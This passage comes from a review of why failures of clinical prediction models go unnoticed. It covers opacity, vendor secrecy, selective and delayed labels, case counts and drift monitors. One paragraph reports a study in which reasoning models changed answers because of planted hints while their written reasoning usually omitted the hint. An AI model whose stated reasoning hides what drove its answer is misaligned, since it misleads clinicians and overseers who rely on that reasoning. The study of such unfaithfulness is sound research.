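A genetic counsellor reviewed the records of 15 flagged patients who had not had an evaluation and judged that 12 should be offered sequencing. This is encouraging, but with only 15 patients the true share could be from about 52% to 96%. A patient who should be offered sequencing also may not have a genetic disease, since sequencing finds a diagnosis in only 25–50% of patients with a suspected genetic illness.

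At its strictest setting, the system also missed most of the patients it was meant to find. It flagged 3.5% (about 72) of 2,049 children from a separate registry of rare-disease patients. A looser setting would find more, but the hospital would have to review many more records.

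## Why failures go unnoticed, and how much opacity contributes

If a model misses a patient with a rare disease, the patient usually goes home with some other diagnosis, and nothing in the record marks the prediction as wrong. Hospital staff may need years to find out that the model is failing. Critics often blame opacity, meaning that users cannot see which features or reasons produced a model's output. But delay has at least four causes, which need different remedies:

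- Under opacity, not even the developers can tell what the model relies on.
- Under vendor secrecy, a company could describe its model and its test results but does not publish them.
- When outcomes are late or missing, a hospital does not learn whether a prediction was right.
- When there are too few cases, a hospital learns the outcomes but cannot distinguish a failing model from bad luck.

Replacing a neural network with a readable formula would remove only the first cause. No study seems to have compared how long hospitals took to notice failures in readable and opaque models, so the evidence on opacity comes from individual cases and experiments.

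### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case. In the 1990s, researchers compared several kinds of model for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. The most accurate was a neural network. Another method produced rules that people could read. According to one of these rules, asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

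In the data, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked. A hospital that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that made their risk low. The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients. It had probably learned the same pattern, which they could have corrected, but it might also have learned others that nobody knew about.

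Caruana and colleagues then built a model that is both flexible and readable. It adds up a separate curve for each input and for some pairs of inputs:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A doctor can look at each of the model's curves and remove any that make no medical sense. The model was about as accurate as a random forest on the pneumonia data. It showed the asthma pattern again, and similar patterns for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain.

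This is strong evidence that opacity can delay the discovery of a fault. A held-out test could not have exposed the asthma rule, because the test patients had received the same intensive care. People found the rule by reading the model, before any patient came to harm, but they had to know already that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia. With an emerging disease, doctors may not yet know which patterns are false.

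Cynthia Rudin makes the general case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Developers often use a second program to explain an opaque model. She argues that such an explanation must be wrong for some patients, because one that always agreed with the model could replace it. An explanation that agrees in 90% of cases is misleading in the other 10%, and users cannot tell which cases those are.

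Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs such as age and blood pressure. She reasons that if many different models fit the data about equally well, which this field calls underspecification, one of them is likely to be simple enough to read. The intensive-care data from Boston are broadly consistent with this, since a regression with nine inputs came within about 0.02 of a neural network's AUROC in later years. The argument is harder to apply to X-rays and tissue slides, where a single pixel means nothing by itself.

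### Explanations of opaque models

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut that the user does not already suspect. They planted shortcuts in the training images. In one experiment, they trained a network to estimate children's stage of development from hand X-rays, after pasting a hospital tag onto the images of children before puberty. In others, they used a striped pattern or a blurred background, and they also ran the tests on knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They classed a network as faulty if adding the shortcut to other images made it switch its answer to the class associated with that shortcut more than 85% of the time.

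The study examined three kinds of explanation. Heat maps mark the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Concept tests measure how much the output depends on a feature the user names. The third kind lists the training images that most influenced the output.

Heat maps highlighted the tag when the test image contained one, but they also tended to highlight it for sound networks that did not rely on it, so a highlighted tag was weak evidence of a fault. No method reliably exposed the blurred background. When the test images contained no shortcut, as is likely when a user does not know what to look for, no method conclusively identified the faulty network. For hand X-rays without a tag, three of the four heat-map techniques produced rather different maps for the faulty and sound networks, but a hospital has no sound version of its network to compare with.

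Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants who had not been warned about shortcuts gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 4 when they saw only its predictions, and 3 when they also saw an explanation. The explanations made them more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. The median fell to 2 only among participants who knew about the possible shortcuts and were given the concept test.

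*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more favourable, arguing that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts. It also points out that researchers have no agreed way to compare these methods, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Jabbour and colleagues tested how model predictions, with and without explanations, affected clinicians' diagnoses in a randomised study in *JAMA* (2023). The 457 participants diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure from written case descriptions with chest X-rays. On their own, they were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a good model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 points when heat maps were added as explanations. Deliberately biased models, including one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them. The difference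 of 2.3 points (after rounding) could easily be due to chance, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2.

Clinicians mostly did not recognise the biased models, even when heat maps highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray. However, each participant saw only a few cases. A clinician who used the same model for months might notice that it diagnosed pneumonia in nearly every patient over 80.

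*The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) concludes that thorough validation protects patients better than explanations of individual predictions. A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a network's prediction but not which features in those parts mattered, and people tend to assume they were the features they would have looked for themselves. Medicine already relies on drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work.

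The comparison with drugs is persuasive for common conditions but weaker for rare and emerging ones, because hospitals lack the patients with known outcomes needed for validation. For these conditions, an explanation that sometimes reveals a fault may be worth having even if it often fails.

Developers can also use explanations to audit a model before release, a less demanding use than helping a doctor with one patient. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2025) audited several skin classifiers by having a second network alter photographs until the classifier changed its answer. Dermatologists then described what had changed. The classifiers responded to the pigment patterns that dermatologists use, but also to the colour balance of the photograph and the texture of the surrounding skin. With this method, nobody has to guess the shortcut in advance, but experts must notice what changed in the images,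 which would be difficult for a feature that humans cannot see.

### Whether written reasoning reflects the model's reasons

Language models can produce written explanations of their answers. DeepRare, the system that did at least as well as specialists on a set of rare-disease cases, lists its reasoning steps with links to its sources. Its developers asked clinical experts to check these chains of reasoning, and the experts agreed with 95.4% of them.

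Doctors can follow the links and judge whether each source supports the diagnosis. But the 95.4% measures whether the reasoning is medically sound, not whether it led to the answer. A model might recognise a published case from its training data, name the disease, and then find sources that support it. The reasoning would look equally convincing, but the method would fail on a patient whose case nobody had published.

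In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain option. When a model switched to the hinted option, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. It did in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. The questions were not clinical and both models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current medical systems.

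Researchers could test DeepRare in a similar way by removing a symptom or source that its reasoning chain presents as decisive and checking whether the diagnosis changes. If it stays the same, the diagnosis probably depended on something else. Gu and colleagues did something close to this when they removed the images from examination questions and found that GPT-5 could still answer many of them.

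### Vendor secrecy

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and the earliest independent validation that Wong and colleagues cite appeared in 2021. By then, many hospitals had been relying on the model for years. The model was a logistic regression, which a list of inputs and weights describes completely, so opacity in the usual sense cannot explain the delay. But the model was proprietary, and if Epic had published the list in 2018, outside researchers could have objected immediately to the use of antibiotics as a predictor.

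Secrecy is at most part of the reason failures go unnoticed. A hospital that runs a model has both the model's scores and its patients' outcomes, and can compare them without knowing the weights. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without making this comparison.

The second version, which Epic released in 2022, had a similar history. The first large validation at several health systems appeared in February 2026. Wong and colleagues cite a video meeting with two Epic representatives in February 2025 as their source for Epic's own results, an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. The independent results were similar or better, so secrecy does not necessarily hide a bad model. But for more than three years, hospitals had no published multicentre evidence of how well the model performed.

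A model can also stay in use after its poor performance is published. Many organisations were still using the first version in 2025, four years after the first independent validation.

Companies that sell language models seldom publish their training data, so outside researchers cannot check whether a test case was in it. They therefore cannot tell how much of a high score comes from leakage.

### Outcomes that never enter the record

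Hospitals learn whether a patient has a disease only if someone looks for it. Researchers call labels selective when an earlier decision determines which outcomes become known.

Suppose 100 patients have a disease and a model flags 80 of them. Doctors test everyone the model flags, so they confirm these 80 cases. Five of the 20 missed patients later receive the right diagnosis by another route. The hospital's records then contain 85 cases, of which the model flagged 80, so its sensitivity appears to be 94% instead of 80%. If the true sensitivity falls to 60%, and a quarter of the missed patients still receive the right diagnosis, the records contain 70 cases, of which the model flagged 60. Its sensitivity then appears to be 86%, so it seems to have fallen by eight percentage points when it actually fell by 20.

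Sepsis research has this problem too. The definition that Wong and colleagues used requires a culture and antibiotics. If both the model and the staff miss a patient's sepsis and nobody gives antibiotics, the patient counts as not having sepsis, and the lack of an alert counts as correct.

Ulichney and Coston correct for selective labels by weighting. If π(x) is the probability that doctors test a patient with characteristics x, each tested patient counts 1/π(x) times. When doctors test one in four patients of a certain kind, each of the tested ones stands for four. A second weight, the ratio of how common such patients are at the new hospital and the old one, adjusts for covariate shift:

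expected loss at the new hospital = average of [(new frequency / old frequency) × (1/π) × loss]

The average includes all patients at the old hospital, with untested patients counted as zero. In experiments with intensive-care records, this estimate was closer to the true loss than estimates from methods that correct for only one of the two problems.

The correction assumes that doctors choose whom to test at random among patients who look alike in the record. A doctor violates this assumption by ordering a test because a patient looks grey and not recording that observation. Ulichney and Coston acknowledge that the data cannot show whether the assumption holds. Weighting also cannot help with patients whom doctors never test.

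A change in testing can also resemble a concept shift. If a hospital starts testing patients with mild symptoms, the recorded relation between symptoms and disease changes, even though the disease has not.

### Late outcomes and substitutes for them

Other outcomes, such as death or a second cancer after treatment, do become known, but late. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests monitoring an earlier outcome as a warning sign. For example, a hospital with a model that predicts 30-day survival could check each week how well it predicts survival to day five. This works only if the same fault affects the predictions of both outcomes.

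A hospital can also produce substitute labels. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports and compares them with an imaging model's predictions. Local staff inspect the disagreements. According to the review, the system that makes the labels may itself be wrong. And if the radiologist and the imaging model both miss a rare disease, staff will have no disagreement to inspect.

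The most reliable labels come from chart review by clinicians or from laboratory confirmation, but *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that these are expensive and slow to obtain. It proposes collecting a few of these labels where they are most informative and combining them with plentiful but possibly biased predictions from other models.

### Alerts that change the outcome

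An alert can prompt treatment that prevents the predicted event. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) shows that a model therefore appears to perform worse as it helps prevent more of these events.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without treatment, and a model flags 200 patients, including 80 of these 100. Its sensitivity is 80% and its PPV is 40%. Staff treat all 200, and the treatment prevents half of the 80 deteriorations. The records then contain 60 deteriorations, 40 of them among flagged patients. The measured sensitivity is 40 of 60, or 67%, and the measured PPV is 40 of 200, or 20%. A hospital that ignored the effect of treatment on these figures might switch off a model that was preventing 40 deteriorations per 1,000 patients.

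The bias was also large in their simulations. When alerts raised the share of patients receiving treatment by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was about 40% below its true value and measured PPV was about 65% below.

To correct the figures, Ansari and colleagues estimate E, the change that the model has caused in the share of patients with the outcome. It equals the average effect of treatment among treated patients, multiplied by the share of patients who receive it, after the model's introduction minus before. In the example, E is −0.04. The corrected values are

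sensitivity = 1 − (share of all patients who deteriorate without an alert) / (share who deteriorate − E)

PPV = measured PPV − E / (share of patients with an alert)

This gives the true figures, 1 − 0.02/0.10 = 80% and 0.20 + 0.04/0.20 = 40%. The share of unflagged patients who stay well needs no correction, because the alerts do not affect their treatment.

The method requires a good estimate of how well the treatment works, which is hard to get from records in which sicker patients receive more treatment. It also applies only to models that make one prediction per patient or stay and influence doctors only through alerts, so it would not fit Epic's sepsis models without changes.

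A simpler solution is to hide the model's output for some randomly chosen patients and measure accuracy among them. Ansari and colleagues object that this may put those patients at risk once the model is part of normal care. Some hospitals add treatment as a model input, but this can increase the error, because the model learns that treated patients are sicker and predicts an even higher risk for them.

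Sepsis alerts can also make a model look better, because they prompt the cultures and antibiotics that define a case. To check whether the second Epic model was only flagging patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis, Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test used in suspected sepsis). AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03, so most of the apparent accuracy did not depend on doctors having acted first.

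### How many cases it takes to notice a failure

Even a hospital with perfect records needs enough cases to tell a failing model from bad luck. Suppose that a model's sensitivity for some disease falls from 80% to 60%. The hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The usual approximation for the number of confirmed cases is

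n = [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.8 − 0.6)]² ≈ 28.6

so the hospital needs about 29. In practice, it would raise the alarm if the model missed ten or more of the 29 patients. A model with a sensitivity of 80% does this about 5% of the time, and one with a sensitivity of 60% about 79% of the time.

At a sepsis frequency of 4%, 29 cases occur among about 725 patients, which a large hospital may see within days. For a disease that affects 1 in 2,000 people, 29 cases require 58,000 patients, which takes more than two years at a hospital with 25,000 patients a year. Ten such hospitals could reach that number in about three months if they pooled their results. A disease that affects one person in a million would require 29 million patients.

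These figures apply only if the hospital learns of every case at once, but it usually learns of the missed cases last. If a hospital sees 29 patients with the disease in a year and the model has a sensitivity of 60%, the model catches about 17 and misses 12. If those 12 are correctly diagnosed four years later, the hospital's records at the end of the first year show only 17 cases, all caught by the model.

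If most missed patients never receive the diagnosis, the task is even harder. In the earlier example, the recorded sensitivity fell only from 94% to 86%, so the same formula requires 66 recorded cases. Since only 70% of true cases enter the records, reaching 66 takes about 94 patients with the disease, among nearly 190,000 patients in total.

Detecting a fault from patient outcomes requires just as many patients when the model is readable. For rare diseases, collecting those outcomes would take years, so opacity matters mainly because it prevents people from finding the fault sooner by inspecting the model.

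Monitoring many diseases at once takes more cases for each. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many cases are needed to certify that a model that can decline to answer is wrong in at most 10% of the answers it gives. If the true error rate is 5%, an 80% chance of certifying one group takes 179 cases, while certifying each of 50 groups takes 450 cases per group. If the true error rate is 9%, close to the limit, the figure for 50 groups rises to 13,407 per group. Most of the paper's experiments are not medical, though one involves classifying lesions. The arithmetic is the same in any field.

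Priye and colleagues respond by merging groups until there are enough cases to certify. For a hospital, this could mean grouping a rare disease with several common ones. The certificate would be valid for the merged group, but the model could still miss nearly every patient with the rare disease without the certificate showing it, as in the hidden stratification that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described.

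### Monitors that do not need outcomes

Because outcomes are late or missing, hospitals and companies often monitor a model's inputs instead. A drift monitor compares recent data with data from a reference period. For a single measurement such as blood pressure, it may use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Other monitors train a classifier to distinguish old records from new ones and raise an alarm if the classifier succeeds.

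Such monitors can detect a new scanner or a much older group of patients, but they are insensitive to rare diseases and to emerging ones with only a handful of cases. With 10,000 patients in each period, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raises an alarm when the gap exceeds about 0.019. A new illness can widen the gap by at most the share of patients it affects, so it would need to affect roughly 2% of patients, or 200 people, before it was likely to trigger an alarm on its own. COVID-19 passed this level in many hospitals.

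An alarm also does not identify the cause. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, give an example from a music service that predicts which customers will cancel. Recorded activity may fall because people listen less, or because a fault in the database replaces their activity with zeros. They tried two methods of estimating the model's current performance without outcomes. Reweighting assumes that the customers have changed, and optimal transport assumes that the recording has. They compared the errors with those from simply assuming that performance had stayed the same:

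| What changed | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

The errors are in the F1 score, which combines PPV and sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1. Each method was accurate only when its assumption was right. When both changes occurred, both methods were worse than assuming no change. A hospital would face the same ambiguity if its recorded blood values fell, since either the patients or the laboratory's software might have changed.

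Another type of monitor estimates accuracy from the model's own confidence. If a well-calibrated model gives its chosen diagnoses an average probability of 90%, about 90% of them should be right. If the average drops to 75% when unfamiliar patients arrive, the monitor lowers its accuracy estimate. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) presents one such tool, MOVAL, which estimated classification accuracy with 36.4% less error than existing methods. The paper says MOVAL can inform safe deployment but not guarantee it. *FMMO* (2026) combines confidence with tests for changed inputs and is designed for covariate shift.

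None of these monitors can reliably detect a concept shift. If treatment improves and patients with the same inputs survive more often, the change appears only in the outcomes, while the model's inputs, outputs and confidence look the same as before.

Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, demonstrate this with artificial data based on a survey of technology workers' mental health, not on clinical records. Their model predicted who had sought treatment. When they gradually weakened the link between mental-health problems at work and seeking treatment, without changing the distribution of the inputs, PPV fell from 78% to below 70%. One monitor raised alarms at 14 of 21 steps, but it started while the model was still working well, and its alarms did not follow the size of the shift. The other monitors gave no reliable warning.

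The result follows from the design, because monitoring the inputs cannot detect a change that does not affect them. The experiment therefore does not show how often input monitoring would miss real concept shifts. In hospitals, the inputs usually change too, which may at least prompt someone to investigate.

Lafrance and colleagues also measured the effect of late outcomes. A monitor that tracked PPV raised its first alarm at the seventh step when outcomes were available immediately, and at the eleventh when they arrived a week late. The monitor raised no alarm when outcomes were delayed by a month or a year, but the simulation covered only about five weeks.

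They recommend simulating plausible changes before deployment to find which would do the most damage. In their example, the model tolerated a weakening of the main link by about a third. Weakening the links for the next four most important inputs did not push PPV below 70%. However, the test covers only changes that somebody has thought of, and it depends on an assumed causal diagram.

Confidence can also fall as errors rise, but by much too little. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) followed two classifiers on posts from Telegram and Reddit, which again are not medical data. On Telegram, the true error rate rose from 13.4% in January to 34.6% in May, while the monitor's uncertainty score rose only from 0.212 to 0.242. The score did not rise between March and May, although errors kept increasing. On Reddit, the error rate rose from 15.3% to 34.5% over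 four years, and the score rose from 0.241 to 0.268. Someone watching these scores might have noticed a change but would not have guessed that errors had more than doubled.

Few organisations seem to monitor concept shift. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of many industries, found that only two of its sources did so. Most attention went to changes in inputs and predictions, which may or may not do harm.

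### What recall and surveillance records show

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices that use AI, and records recalls and reports of harm. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that 43 of 903 devices (4.8%) had been recalled, half of them within 1.2 years of authorisation. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers devices cleared up to July 2023, found that 5.8% had been recalled and 5.2% had reports of harm or malfunction, both lower than the rates for other devices that came through the same approval route.

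These low rates could mean that the devices are safe, or that nobody notices when they fail. The short time to recall also offers little reassurance, because many of the devices were new, and a device that has been on sale for two years cannot yet have been recalled in its fifth year.

Recalls are also a poor measure of failure under distribution shift because they have many causes, and a count of recalls gives a scanner with a faulty part the same weight as a model that misses tumours. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorts recalls into categories that include physical hazards and loss of function as well as diagnostic errors.

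Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one but does not require prospective tests on patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* counts 1,357 cleared devices, 78% of them for radiology, and finds very little evidence on whether they improve patients' health. According to *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, missing information on clinical performance was one of the factors most strongly associated with a higher risk of recall. This association does not establish cause, but it is consistent with Ghassemi and colleagues' emphasis on validation.

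In a study cited by *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*, only about 9% of FDA-approved AI devices for healthcare had a plan for monitoring after approval.

Without such monitoring, regulators depend on reports from manufacturers, hospitals and patients. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examines the FDA's database of these reports and states that it is unclear how well the system captures problems specific to AI. Reporting suits visible events, such as a pump stopping, but a gradual fall in sensitivity produces no single event to report, and each missed diagnosis looks like an ordinary medical error.

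*Methodologies for generating and evaluating clinical and performance evidence*, a review of medical devices in general, lists under-reporting, late signals and missing denominators among the weaknesses of surveillance data. Missing denominators matter most for rare diseases. Three reports of a missed diagnosis could represent three errors among five patients with the disease or among 500, and the database does not show which.
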